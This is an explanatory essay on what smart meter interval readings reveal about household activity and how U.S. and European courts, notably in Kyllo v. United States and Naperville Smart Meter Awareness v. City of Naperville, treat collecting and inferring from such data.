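# Court rulings on smart meter data and the legality of inferring activity from power use

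## What power readings reveal and which legal rules apply

A smart meter records electricity use at short intervals and usually sends the readings to the utility. Activity in a building uses power, so a long run of readings is also a record of that activity. Courts and regulators in the United States, Canada and Europe have ruled on when a public body may collect that record and what it may conclude from it. Most of the rulings concern homes, and several began with police looking for cannabis grown indoors. Data centres raise a newer version of the question, because a government may want to infer from a site's power use what kind of computing happens there.

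### Meters, intervals and load signatures

With a traditional meter, the utility typically collects one total a month. A smart meter stores a separate total for every fixed step of time, and the resulting series is called interval data. A 31-day month produces 744 hourly readings, or 2,976 at 15-minute steps. The usual step varies by country. According to *Information-theoretic grid topology reconstruction using low-precision smart meter data*, most Canadian smart meters take a reading every 15 minutes, those in Norway, the United Kingdom and France every 30 minutes, and older home meters in California every 30 or 60 minutes.

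Each reading is only an amount of energy. To get from amounts to activities, analysts rely on load signatures, the characteristic patterns in which particular appliances or machines draw power. A kettle takes about 3 kilowatts (kW) for a few minutes. An electric car takes several kilowatts for hours, often at night. *Few Labels are all you need* (2025), a paper on locating appliances in meter data, treats the total at any moment t as a sum:

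P(t) = a₁(t) + a₂(t) + … + a_N(t) + ε(t)

Here a₁ to a_N are the power draws of the N appliances in the building, and ε is measurement error. The meter supplies only P(t), so the software has to infer the separate terms from it.

George Hart described the classic way to identify appliances from a home's total power use in 1992. The program looks for a jump in the total, measures its size, waits for a matching fall, and compares the size and duration with known patterns. It treats each appliance as a device with a few states, such as off and on. *Questionnaire-Guided Disaggregation of Energy Appliance Use for Domestic Smart Meter Data* (Nanjundamurthy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) still applies rules of this kind to Irish half-hourly readings. It counts a sustained block of 5 kW or more as a car on a wall charger, and one between 2.3 and 3.8 kW as an immersion water heater. Other systems learn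 the patterns from homes where researchers have put a separate meter on every appliance.

Much of an appliance's signature is very brief. A refrigerator motor, for example, draws a short surge of current as it starts, and the shape of that surge helps identify the machine. *The Price of Undersampling Nonintrusive Electrical Data* (Martínez, Langham and colleagues, 2026) compared recordings made 16,000 times a second in British homes with the six-second readings that most researchers use, and found that the slower readings lost start-up surges and other identifying detail. A 15-minute reading merges 150 of those six-second steps into one number. The meter may measure many times a second internally, so the limit is often what it saves and sends.

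### One household on one day

Suppose two people live in a house with gas heating, an electric shower and an electric car. The refrigerator, the router and a few devices on standby together draw a steady 0.2 kW. Lights and a television add another 0.2 kW in the evening. The figures in the table are invented.

| What happens | Hourly readings (kWh) | 15-minute readings (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 01:00–04:00: the car charges at 7 kW | 7.20 in each of three hours | 1.80 in each of twelve steps |
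| 06:47: a 3 kW kettle runs for three minutes | 0.35 | 0.20 in one step |
| 07:02: a 9 kW shower runs for eight minutes | 1.40 | 1.25 in one step, then 0.05 |
| 08:00–17:30: the house is empty | 0.20 until 17:00, then 0.30 | 0.05 until 17:30, then 0.10 |
| 18:00–18:45: the oven averages 2 kW | 1.90 | 0.60 in each of three steps, then 0.10 |
| 23:00: lights and television go off | 0.40 falls to 0.20 | 0.10 falls to 0.05 |

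The day's total is 29.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh). If every day of a 31-day month were the same, the monthly total would be about 922 kWh. That figure would fit a household with an electric car, electric heating or several children equally well, and it doesn't show when the power was used.

Hourly data reveal much more. Three consecutive hours above 7 kWh in the middle of the night are hard to explain except by an electric car charging. The flat stretch through the working day suggests an empty house, and the small rise between 17:00 and 18:00 suggests that somebody came home. The morning is less clear, since the 1.40 kWh used between 07:00 and 08:00 could be a short shower or an oven running for a little over half an hour.

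Readings every 15 minutes remove most of that doubt. A reading of 1.25 kWh in 15 minutes means an average draw of 5 kW, and few household appliances other than an electric shower draw that much and then stop. The observer can place the return home between 17:30 and 17:45. The observer still cannot be sure that a kettle was used, since a 1.8 kW hairdryer running for five minutes would give the same reading. But an observer who wants to know when the household gets up does not need to tell them apart, and *Privacy-Preserving Analytics for Smart Meter (AMI) Data* (2025) gives coffee and hairdryer use as signs of waking. An empty house at noon and a sleeping one at five in the morning also give the same reading, 0.05 kWh, and the observer distinguishes them by the time of day.

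In *Délibération n° 2012-404 du 15 novembre 2012*, the CNIL, France's data protection authority, warned that meter readings taken every 10 minutes can show when people get up, go to bed and are away, and, under certain conditions, how many people are in the home.

### What longer intervals hide

How much privacy a longer interval between readings provides depends on what an observer wants to learn. Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles*, trained software to predict lasting household traits from a single week of readings. The traits included the number of residents, the home's floor area and whether it has a swimming pool. Of the 1,589 Austrian households they started with, 1,208 had usable data. Their score runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for random guessing and +1 for perfect prediction. For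 identifying homes with more than two residents, the score was 0.57 with 15-minute data and 0.54 with hourly data. Moving to hourly readings therefore protected the households studied very little. Across the traits, accuracy fell as the interval grew from an hour to a day, then stayed roughly level up to seven days. Floor area could still be predicted fairly well from coarse data because a large home has a higher minimum load at all hours, whereas detecting a pool depended more on fine timing.

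Individual appliances are harder to detect when meter readings are less frequent. In *Appliance Detection Using Very Low-Frequency Smart Meter Time Series* (2023), Petralia, Charpentier and colleagues tested eleven detection methods on five household datasets. The average detection score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was almost 0.1 lower with 30-minute readings than with one-minute readings. Scores fell most for kettles and microwave ovens, and dishwashers and washing machines became hard to tell apart.

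In Irish work on half-hourly data, Nanjundamurthy and colleagues estimated how one home's electricity divided among nine categories of use, then compared the result with the supplier's own estimates. Estimates based on a short questionnaire about the household alone were off by 3.34 percentage points on average. Those based on meter data alone were off by 18.08 points, and those based on both were off by 3.17. The evidence is limited because it covers one home and the benchmark was itself an estimate, but it suggests that a good part of what an observer infers from such coarse data may come from already knowing the household. Large, long loads are the exception. The same team's software flagged substantial car charging at 283 of 2,968 Irish meters, though there was no ground truth to check those results against.

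### The Fourth Amendment test

In the United States, the main constitutional limit is the Fourth Amendment, which protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. A court first decides whether the government conducted a search, meaning an intrusion on a protected privacy or property interest. If not, the Fourth Amendment claim fails, however revealing the information. If so, the court then decides whether the search was reasonable and therefore lawful.

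Courts usually settle the first step with a test from *Katz v. United States* (1967). Government agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth and recorded Katz's half of a call. The Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that a search requires physical intrusion into a protected area, because the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". Later courts took their test from Justice John Harlan's separate opinion, which the National Constitution Center reprints in part. The person must have shown an actual expectation of privacy, and society must be prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable. What a person exposes to the plain view of outsiders is not protected. According to Teaching American History's *Katz v. US*, the Court declared in *United States v. Jones* (2012) that *Katz* had added to the older rule about physical trespass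 without replacing it.

In a footnote to *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court addressed the worry that a government could abolish an expectation of privacy by announcing that it will watch. If the government declared on national television that officers would enter all homes without warrants, the Court wrote, people might stop expecting privacy there, and courts would then have to ask what privacy people ought to have. By the same reasoning, a leaflet telling customers about 15-minute readings would probably not settle whether collecting them is a search.

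At the second step, police investigating a crime ordinarily need a warrant. When the government has another purpose, courts may weigh the intrusion on privacy against the public interest. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, did so in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). It held that the city's collection of 15-minute readings was a search, but a reasonable one.

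### Information in a company's hands

Under the third-party doctrine, a person generally loses Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court applied this rule to bank records. It reasoned that a depositor takes the risk that the bank will pass the information to the government, even if the depositor shared it for a limited purpose and trusted the bank to keep it confidential.

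*Smith* extended the reasoning to telephones. After a robbery in Baltimore, the victim received threatening calls from a man who said he was the robber. At the request of the police, and without a warrant, the telephone company installed a pen register, which records the numbers dialled from a line but not the conversation. It recorded a call to the victim from Michael Smith's home, and the police used this to get a warrant to search the house. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the use of the pen register was not a search. The Court reasoned that callers know they must convey numbers to the company and that the company can record them, so Smith had "assumed the risk" of disclosure. The Court considered it irrelevant that telephone companies usually kept no record of local calls like this one.

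The third-party doctrine fits electricity in part, since nobody can buy power from a utility without the utility measuring it. A monthly total is somewhat like a list of dialled numbers. The comparison is weaker for interval data, because the Court stressed that a pen register does not capture the contents of a call, and a day of 15-minute readings comes closer to showing what a household did that day. The Court has also declined to apply the doctrine to some phone location records, in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and *Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

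These rules bind only governments, so a private company that studies its customers' readings for its own reasons does not conduct a Fourth Amendment search, although other laws may restrict it. When a city owns the utility, the government itself is reading the meter, and the collection alone can be a search. When investors own it, the constitutional question usually arises later, when officials ask for the readings, and the customer must then overcome *Miller* and *Smith*. A private company can also be treated as a government agent. In *Smith* the telephone company made its recording at the request of the police, and the Court assumed that this was government action.

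### Warrants, subpoenas and administrative searches

A warrant is a judge's prior permission to search. The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to be based on probable cause, roughly a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime, and to specifically describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized.

A subpoena is an order to hand over records. The recipient gathers the records, instead of officers entering to search for them, and can challenge the order in court before complying. A government agency can often issue an administrative subpoena without asking a judge first. If the recipient objects, the court generally applies a much lower standard than probable cause, considering whether the agency has authority for its inquiry, whether the records are relevant, and whether the demand is too vague or burdensome.

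An administrative search is an inspection to enforce regulations, such as a fire or housing code, and the Fourth Amendment applies to it. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court held that a city needed a warrant to inspect a home if the occupant refused entry. But it allowed judges to issue inspection warrants on looser grounds, such as the age and condition of buildings in the area, without suspicion of the particular home.

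### European rules

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone a right to respect for private and family life, home and correspondence. The convention binds the member states of the Council of Europe, a larger group than the European Union, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints under it. The court's analysis, like the American one, has two stages. The court first decides whether a public authority interfered with the right. It then decides whether the interference had a basis in law, pursued an aim listed in Article 8 (such as public safety or the prevention of crime) and was necessary in a democratic society. Necessity includes proportionality, so a measure that goes further than its aim requires can fail.

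The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since May 2018, covers private companies as well as most public bodies, so it matters less who owns the utility. Police work on crime comes under a separate directive. The GDPR applies to personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable living person. Readings from the house in the example are personal data if the supplier can link them to a customer, whether or not anybody analyses them. A company itself has no personal data, though its employees and customers do.

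Under the GDPR, anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis. There are six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, and the legitimate interests of the organisation or a third party where the person's own interests do not override them. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests when carrying out their tasks.

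Purpose limitation is the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. A supplier that collects 15-minute readings to bill a cheap night tariff could not simply pass them to an insurer that wants to know when its customers sleep. In *Miller*, by contrast, the depositor had shared information for a limited purpose, but that gave it no constitutional protection. The idea of purpose limitation is older than the GDPR. In its 2012 recommendation, the CNIL confined detailed consumption curves to running the grid, tailoring tariffs and providing extra services, and called for the customer's express consent for the last two.

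### Workload inference

Workload inference means concluding from a computing site's power use what kind of computing it is doing, such as training an AI model. It applies the reasoning behind load signatures to data centres, with computing jobs instead of household appliances.

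## Kyllo v. United States: heat images of a home

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) is the leading American ruling on what officials may learn about the inside of a home from the energy it gives off. Federal agents pointed a heat-sensing camera at Danny Kyllo's home in Florence, Oregon, without a warrant, and concluded that he was growing marijuana under strong lamps. The Court held by five votes to four that using the camera was an unlawful search. Although the case involved no smart meter, the agents also relied on Kyllo's electricity records, and the justices disagreed sharply about whether drawing conclusions from outside measurements can amount to a search.

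### The scan and the warrant

In 1991 William Elliott, an agent of the federal Bureau of Land Management, was investigating a suspected marijuana ring when the inquiry led him to Tova Shook, the original target's daughter. She lived in a building of three adjoining homes, and Kyllo lived in the middle one. *Brief for the United States*, the government's Supreme Court filing by Waxman, Robinson and colleagues, summarises the evidence Elliott gave the judge who issued the warrant. An informant had overheard Kyllo say, about two years earlier, that he had marijuana for sale. Police had also arrested Luanne Kyllo, whom Elliott described as Kyllo's wife, on drug charges. Elliott did not mention that the couple had divorced.

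Elliott had also subpoenaed utility records. Between May and December 1991, Shook's home used an unusual amount of electricity for three or four months and then less for three months, while Kyllo's use was high throughout. In Elliott's experience, growers often started plants in one place and moved them to another, so he took the two patterns as signs of a single operation across both homes. This was an early example of inferring activity from power use, based on changes over months instead of minutes.

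Elliott's account of Kyllo's electricity use was not very reliable. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, wrote in *United States v. Kyllo* (1999) that he had judged what was normal from a spreadsheet for estimating average use. In 1994 an earlier panel had found his account false and misleading. It also accepted that Elliott had not misled the judge knowingly or recklessly, so the account could still count towards the warrant.

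At 3:20 in the morning on 16 January 1992, Elliott and Sergeant Dan Haas of the Oregon National Guard parked across the street from the building. Haas scanned it from the passenger seat, using an Agema Thermovision 210 thermal imager. They then drove round and scanned the back. The whole operation took a few minutes. A thermal imager detects the infrared radiation that almost all objects emit, and shows warm areas as white and cool ones as black. Operators prefer to scan at night because sunlight warms walls and roofs. The roof over Kyllo's garage and one side wall looked hot compared with the rest of his home, and his home looked much warmer than the neighbouring homes.

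The imager showed only relative warmth, not temperatures, and could not see through walls. In a courtroom demonstration it failed to detect a person standing behind a window, although such devices can sometimes register heat through glass and can detect activity through an open window. An operator could not tell from the image alone that anyone was growing marijuana. Judge John Noonan, who dissented in the Ninth Circuit, pointed out that the operator was comparing buildings without knowing anything about their insulation. Kyllo's expert said an operator could make a wall look hotter than it was by turning up the camera's settings.

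The judge issued a warrant based on the tips, the utility records and the scan, and the agents found more than 100 plants. Kyllo pleaded guilty but kept the right to challenge the evidence on appeal. He received a 63-month sentence.

A Ninth Circuit panel first ruled for Kyllo in 1998, by two votes to one. The judge who wrote that opinion then resigned, and the panel, with a replacement judge, ruled two to one for the government. It reasoned that Kyllo had done nothing to hide the "waste heat" leaving his home, and that shapeless hot spots revealed no intimate details. Four other federal appeals courts had already approved thermal imaging without a warrant. Judge Noonan, dissenting, objected that people throw away rubbish on purpose but lose heat without thinking about it. He argued that they expect what happens inside the house to stay private.

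### The rule

Justice Antonin Scalia wrote the Supreme Court's opinion, which Justices Souter, Thomas, Ginsburg and Breyer joined. He acknowledged the common criticism that the *Katz* test is circular, since people's reasonable expectations depend partly on what courts have told them to expect. But he thought courts had a firmer standard for the interior of a home, which was the degree of privacy people had against the government when the Fourth Amendment was adopted in the eighteenth century. Courts could refuse to let technology erode that privacy.

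The resulting rule has three conditions:

- the government uses a device that is not in general public use;
- it uses the device to explore details of a private home;
- it could not previously have known those details without physically entering.

When all three conditions are met, using the device is a search, and the search is presumed unreasonable without a warrant. The Thermovision scan met them because it revealed how warm parts of Kyllo's home were, which nobody outside could have determined that night without such a device.

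### Why inference was no defence

The government argued that the imager had detected only heat on the outside of the building, and that the agents had only inferred a source inside. Scalia replied that the microphone in *Katz* had also picked up only sound waves that reached the outside of the telephone booth. Similarly, a satellite photographing a house from many miles away would capture only light that had left the house. Accepting this argument, he wrote, would leave homeowners "at the mercy of advancing technology".

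The agents' need to interpret the image did not help the government either. Almost all surveillance devices, including radar that can detect people through walls, produce output that a person must interpret. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), police inferred from a radio beeper's signal that a can of ether was inside a house, and the Court held that monitoring the beeper was an unlawful search.

In a footnote, the majority agreed with the dissenters that an inference on its own is not a search. The search in *Kyllo* was the measurement of heat coming out of the house. After *Kyllo*, officials cannot defend taking a measurement by saying that they still had to work out what it meant. But the ruling gives householders no separate ground to object when officials analyze readings they obtained lawfully. Software that finds a car charger in a year of interval data therefore raises a *Kyllo* problem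 only if collecting the data was itself a search.

The Court did not decide whether obtaining Kyllo's electricity records was a search. The government noted in its brief that Elliott's reliance on them was no longer in dispute. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in dissent that police could properly draw conclusions about a home from sources such as subpoenaed utility records, and the majority did not challenge that example.

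### Why every detail of the home counted

The government's other main argument was that the scan had revealed nothing intimate. It relied on an earlier decision about aerial photographs of a chemical plant, but Scalia said that decision did not apply because an industrial complex does not have the special protection of a home. In a home, he wrote, "all details are intimate details". An officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug has still conducted a search. Monitoring the beeper in *Karo* was also a search, although it revealed only a can of ether.

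Scalia also thought a rule limited to intimate details would be unworkable. A crude imager might reveal when someone takes a nightly bath, while a far more advanced one might reveal only that somebody had left a cupboard light on. Courts would have to decide, activity by activity, which ones were intimate, and police officers could not know what a device would reveal before switching it on.

An earlier trial-court case, *United States v. Field* (1994), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, showed the need for such a rule. The imager could not identify the heat source, which was a dehumidifier, but the court held that the image still revealed facts about activity inside the house. The court also considered a heat image more detailed than "mere records of gas or electrical usage". That comparison was fair for a monthly bill, but it is much less convincing for 15-minute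 readings, because a month of them can show when the household sleeps.

If courts treated a smart meter as the kind of device that *Kyllo* covers, it would not matter that an observer could mistake a hairdryer for a kettle, because the use of either would be a detail of the home.

### The dissent

Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justices O'Connor and Kennedy joined Stevens's dissent. Stevens distinguished surveillance that gives direct access to a private space from inferences drawn from public information, and he thought Kyllo's case plainly involved the second. He reasoned that heat leaving a building enters the public domain, just as cooking smells do. A passer-by might feel warm air from a vent or notice snow melting faster on one part of a roof. Stevens argued that an officer would not be conducting an unreasonable search if a neighbour let him onto her land to confirm this with a thermometer,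 and he saw no reason to treat a similar measurement from across the street differently.

The Court's precedents gave Stevens a good deal of support. It had allowed police to examine rubbish left out for collection, record the numbers dialled from a home and observe smoke from chimneys. Each can lead an officer to conclusions about what is happening indoors. Stevens thought it absurd to call drawing such conclusions a search, whether they were right or wrong.

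Justice Stevens, in dissent, also rejected the comparison with *Katz*. The microphone in that case captured the words of a conversation that only someone in the booth could otherwise have heard, while the imager captured relative amounts of heat and nothing about what produced them. He argued that a closer comparison would be a device that measured only how loud the conversation was. He saw a real public interest in letting officials use instruments to detect smoke, dangerous gases or radiation coming from buildings. He considered the competing privacy interest trivial, since few people care whether anyone notices how warm their walls are, and the rare person who wants to hide extraordinary heat could install better insulation.

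Stevens finally objected that the new rule was both too broad and too narrow. It might treat the use of a device that detected only illegal drugs as a search, although the Court had held that a drug dog's sniff is not one. It also protected only homes, and he thought that using a device should count as a search if it was equivalent to being inside an office. He would have left legislatures to deal with new technology.

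The majority persuasively answered the claim that heat outside a wall is public. Stevens accepted that using some more powerful devices would be a search, but even the most advanced thermal imagers measure only what reaches the outside of a wall. Whether surveillance is lawful therefore has to depend on how much the device reveals, not on where it takes its measurement. The majority also had good practical reasons for refusing to rank the details of home life by how intimate they are.

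The majority's answer to the melting snow was weaker. Scalia wrote that police could learn how many people are in a house by watching it for a year, but that this would not make it lawful to break in and count them. But breaking in is unlawful for other reasons, while the Court still had to decide whether thermal imaging was unlawful. The argument also fits poorly with the Court's rule, which depends on whether the government could have learned the same thing without entering. Scalia's factual point, that nobody outside could have detected the relative heat that night, avoids this difficulty, but it suggests that the result might have been different after a snowfall.

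The majority did not respond directly to the concern about gas and radiation. One answer is that such monitoring could be a search and still be reasonable, as the Seventh Circuit later held about the smart meter readings in *Naperville*.

### The remand and later warrants

The Supreme Court left open whether prosecutors could use the plants as evidence. It sent the case back to decide whether the warrant would have been justified without the thermal scan and, if not, whether there was another basis for admitting the evidence. On 3 August 2001, the Ninth Circuit's order in *United States v. Kyllo* (2001) returned the case to the trial court to decide these questions. Without the scan, only the tips, the material about Luanne Kyllo and the electricity records supported the warrant. Judges had already found that Elliott described the electricity records misleadingly.

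Police can still scan a home with a warrant, so some later disputes have been about how much evidence that warrant requires. In *United States v. Kattaria*, a panel of the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld a thermal-imaging warrant, reasoning that a scan should require less evidence than an ordinary search and, alternatively, that the police had enough evidence even by the ordinary standard. Kattaria asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the lower standard contradicted *Kyllo*.

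### "General public use"

The condition that a device must not be in general public use came from earlier cases about aircraft. In 1986 the Court held that police could look into a fenced yard from 1,000 feet, partly because private and commercial flights were routine. In *Kyllo* the majority said that thermal imaging was clearly not routine, and declined to reconsider the condition.

Stevens doubted that thermal imagers were rare in 2001. The manufacturer had made nearly a thousand of the model that Haas used, and between 4,000 and 5,000 of its predecessor. There were another 5,000 to 6,000 units of a competing product. Anyone could rent an imager from half a dozen national companies, and businesses commonly used them to find loose electrical connections and damp roofs. The majority did not specify how common a device would have to become. Stevens also called the condition "somewhat perverse",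 because the protection would disappear once intrusive equipment became widespread, which is when privacy is in greater danger.

Thermal cameras are now ordinary consumer products. Some attach to a phone and cost a few hundred dollars, and homeowners use them to find missing insulation. If the protection always ends once a device is in general public use, police could probably repeat the Florence scan today without a warrant.

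The wording of *Kyllo* does not require that result. The Court held that using the device is a search "at least where (as here)" it is not in general public use, which leaves open whether using a common device is also a search. The Court's aim of preserving an eighteenth-century level of privacy in the home also suggests that protection should continue even if cameras become cheaper.

Lower courts have read *Kyllo*'s "general public use" condition both ways. In 2022, police in Waterbury, Connecticut, held iPhones up to the tinted windows of Christopher Poller's parked car and used the cameras to see inside, where they saw two guns and a bag of something they could not identify. The trial judge held in 2023 that this was not a search because phone cameras are in general public use. His ruling, published on FindLaw, quotes the Seventh Circuit's view in *Naperville* that even extremely invasive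 technology can escape the warrant requirement if it is in general public use.

On 20 February 2025 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the result for different reasons in *United States v. Poller*. The court emphasised that *Kyllo* was about homes and that people have less privacy in cars. The phones had also only helped the officers see what they could have seen unaided, such as by cupping their hands around their eyes near the glass. In a footnote, the judges doubted that general public use of a technology always ends protection. If it did, they wrote, they would "struggle mightily" to preserve even minimal privacy in the home.

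The footnote also set out the practical problems with such a rule. A court would have to decide how broadly to define the technology. Dogs are common but trained drug dogs are not, and Supreme Court justices had disagreed in 2013 about which of these mattered. A court would also have to decide how widespread a device must be and who counts as the public. The Supreme Court had suggested in 1986 that a precise camera used in mapmaking was widely available enough, whereas the Seventh Circuit found that smart meters were not, because only part of one specialised industry had adopted them. People may also own a device without using it as the police do. Many people carry a phone, but some would be surprised to learn that its camera can see through tinted glass. Similarly, a homeowner using a thermal camera to look for draughts usually points it at their own walls.

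This part of *Poller* is not binding because the judges expressly did not rely on it. It also conflicts with *United States v. Hay* (2024), which the footnote quotes. In *Hay*, the Tenth Circuit read the Supreme Court's cases to mean that viewing a place with generally available technology is not a search.

State constitutions can give more protection than the Fourth Amendment. In *State v. McKelvey* (2024), the Alaska Supreme Court held that the Alaska constitution required state troopers to get a warrant before using a zoom lens to photograph a man's property from a small aircraft. The state had unsuccessfully argued, among other things, that the camera and lens were commercially available, according to the digital rights group EFF. According to Leary's (2024) case summary, *State v. McKelvey*, the court was concerned that such photography could have a "chilling effect" on Alaskans' sense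 of security. A lower court had thought the flight probably did not violate the Fourth Amendment, so the choice of constitution may well have decided the case.

Oregon's Court of Appeals also ruled against warrantless aerial surveillance in July 2025 (West Linn Tidings, *Oregon police erred in use of aerial surveillance camera for marijuana bust*, 2025). In that case, a police sergeant in a plane at nearly 5,000 feet had noticed a suspected marijuana farm while investigating someone else (Jefferson Public Radio, *Oregon police erred in use of aerial surveillance camera for marijuana bust*, 2025).

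Drones are likely to be the subject of future disputes because anybody can buy one. Criminal Legal News' *Modern Drone Surveillance* (February 2026) describes a lawsuit in which a woman named Meyer cited *Kyllo* against drone surveillance of her property. Judge Gilliam dismissed the case, holding that *Kyllo* had not clearly established a right to be free from warrantless drone surveillance. Officials are usually immune from damages claims unless earlier rulings had made the right clear, so a court can dismiss a claim on this ground without deciding whether the drone flight was a search.

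## Naperville v. its residents: 15-minute meter readings as a lawful search

*Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018) applied *Kyllo* to smart meters. A residents' group argued that their city was unlawfully searching homes by recording electricity use every 15 minutes. The Seventh Circuit agreed that the recording was a search but held that the search was reasonable and therefore lawful. EFF, which had filed a brief urging the court to protect the data, called the case the first on whether the Fourth Amendment covers smart meter readings.

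### The city's meters

Naperville, an Illinois city of about 148,000 people, owns its electric utility. In April 2010 the city council signed an agreement with the US Department of Energy for an $11 million grant from the money Congress had set aside to modernise the grid. The programme gave grants to 99 electricity providers and paid up to half the cost of each project, according to *What Constitutes a Reasonable Search* (Pedroza, 2019). In January 2012 the utility began replacing customers' old meters with ones that record each home's use every 15 minutes. The city keeps the readings for up to three years, or about 105,000 readings per home.

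Residents had to buy their electricity from the city and could not refuse the 15-minute readings. The only alternative was a "non-wireless" meter. *The Fourth Amendment in Your Shower* (Franklin, 2021) explains that customers who chose it paid an installation fee and a monthly charge. This meter took the same 15-minute readings, but a worker collected them by hand. That may have satisfied people who were worried about radio signals, but it gave them no more privacy.

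The group, Naperville Smart Meter Awareness, failed to stop the programme through a local ballot and also sued. It alleged that the readings showed when people were at home, when they slept and ate, which appliances they had and when they used them. It said car-charging data could also reveal their travel routines. The group relied on the Fourth Amendment and on the Illinois constitution, which expressly forbids unreasonable "invasions of privacy". Illinois courts generally interpret matching state and federal provisions alike, so the Seventh Circuit used one analysis for both claims.

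### Allegations taken as true

The case never reached trial. The federal district court dismissed two versions of the group's complaint and refused to allow a third because it thought that version would fail too. According to EFF, the judge had accepted that smart meters reveal no more about a home than old meters do. The appeals court had to decide whether the proposed complaint described a constitutional violation, assuming its factual allegations were true.

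Nobody tested what Naperville's readings revealed. The appeal judges based their description of the data on the complaint, academic articles on load signatures and the website of a company whose software identifies appliances in meter data. Judge Michael Kanne, writing for a unanimous three-judge panel, acknowledged near the end of the opinion that the court was accepting the allegations of the residents' group. A city in a later case could bring evidence that its own readings reveal less than the court accepted here.

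### Why collecting the readings was a search

Kanne compared the readings with the heat image in *Kyllo*, which had shown only that something in the house was giving off a lot of energy. The data the residents described were at least as rich. City officials could use them to draw the same conclusion as the agents in *Kyllo*, since very high readings at odd hours might point to lamps for growing marijuana. By comparing the readings with the load signature of such lamps, officials could be more confident than someone using a thermal imager. They could also check many homes over many years with little effort. The need to interpret the readings made no difference, because the Supreme Court had already rejected that defence.

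The court next considered *Kyllo*'s condition that the device not be in general public use. Kanne admitted that its limits were unclear, but he read it as excluding technology that is both widely available and routinely used by the general public, such as the aircraft from which police looked into a yard in an earlier case. Smart meters were not in general public use, he wrote, because only "a portion of a highly specialized industry" had adopted them.

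Naperville's other defence was the third-party doctrine. The city argued that residents had voluntarily shared information about their usage by choosing to buy electricity. One of the court's two answers was that no third party was involved, since the residents were objecting to collection by the city's own utility. The court distinguished *United States v. McIntyre* (2011), in which police had obtained traditional meter readings from a utility, on the same ground.

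The court's other answer was that people have no real choice about buying electricity. It relied on *Carpenter*, which the Supreme Court had decided after the Naperville lawyers argued their appeal. Kanne reasoned that if people do not meaningfully agree to reveal their movements by using a mobile phone, they do not agree to near-constant monitoring by having electricity at home. The judges wrote only that they "doubt" the third-party doctrine extends so far. They did not need to decide, because they had already found that no third party was involved. *Naperville* therefore gives some support to customers of a privately owned utility, where there is a third party, but no firm ruling.

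### Camara and the reasons for allowing the search

Under *Kyllo*, courts presume that a warrantless home search is unreasonable, but Naperville overcame that presumption. Because the city was not investigating crime, the court could weigh the intrusion on residents against the public benefit. It began its analysis with *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967).

In *Camara*, a San Francisco tenant refused to let a housing inspector into his home without a warrant, and the city charged him with an offence. The city argued that inspections placed little burden on occupants, that its ordinances contained safeguards, and that judges were poorly equipped to review the policy behind an inspection. The Supreme Court accepted that a routine inspection is less hostile than a police search for evidence. But it found it "surely anomalous" for the Constitution to protect people's homes fully only when the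 authorities suspected them of a crime. Without a warrant requirement, occupants would be subject to the inspector's discretion. An official's entry could also threaten a family's security, and an inspection could lead to prosecution, because cities enforced most fire, health and housing codes through the criminal law. The Court therefore required a warrant when an occupant refused entry, but allowed judges to issue one on looser grounds than in a criminal investigation.

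Kanne took the Supreme Court's reasons for requiring a warrant in *Camara* and found that few of them applied in Naperville:

- Utility employees, not police, collected and reviewed the readings, and they had no aim of prosecuting anyone.
- Nobody had to enter a home.
- The readings were unlikely to lead to prosecution, since using too much electricity was "not yet a crime in Naperville".
- The city had promised, in its Smart Grid Customer Bill of Rights, not to give customer data to outsiders, including the police, without a warrant or court order.

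The court weighed this reduced privacy interest against the benefits of smart meters. Utilities can restore power faster and send fewer workers to read meters. They can also charge more at busy times, which encourages customers to use power when the grid is less strained. The court considered these benefits substantial enough to make the search reasonable.

The court had no more evidence for the benefits than for the residents' allegations. It relied on the city's grant agreement, a federal web page and a review article. It did not ask which benefits required a separate 15-minute record for every home, or why the city needed to keep the records for three years. Remote reading saves labour at any interval, for example, and a meter can report a power cut without a history of the household's consumption. Pedroza points out that utilities can offer time-based prices without smart meters. American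 courts do not generally insist on the least intrusive method, so the answers might not have changed the result, but they would have shown how much the city gained in return for the loss of privacy.

The court's view that prosecution was unlikely is also incomplete, because stealing electricity is a crime. Companies advertise software that finds theft in smart meter data, and, as Pedroza notes, the court did not consider a utility that used its readings this way. Such a utility would be looking for evidence of a crime, even if its main concern was lost revenue.

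### The court's two warnings

The judges stressed that their conclusion depended on the circumstances in Naperville. They warned that it could change if a city collected data at shorter intervals, or if police or other city officials outside the utility could get the data more easily.

The court did not specify how short an interval would be too short, but more frequent readings make individual appliances easier to detect. NRECA, the trade association for customer-owned rural utilities, reports in *Electric Cooperatives Continue to Lead Industry AMI Deployment* (2026) that many of its members have replaced their first smart meters, or plan to, with models that collect data at shorter intervals. A city-owned utility that made the same upgrade could weaken its legal position, even if it did not intend to watch its customers more closely.

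The warning about access applies to other officials as well as the police. If a housing department searched the readings for illegally divided homes, for instance, the utility's own staff would no longer be the only people reviewing the data. The city would also have a new purpose, which the benefits to the grid could not justify.

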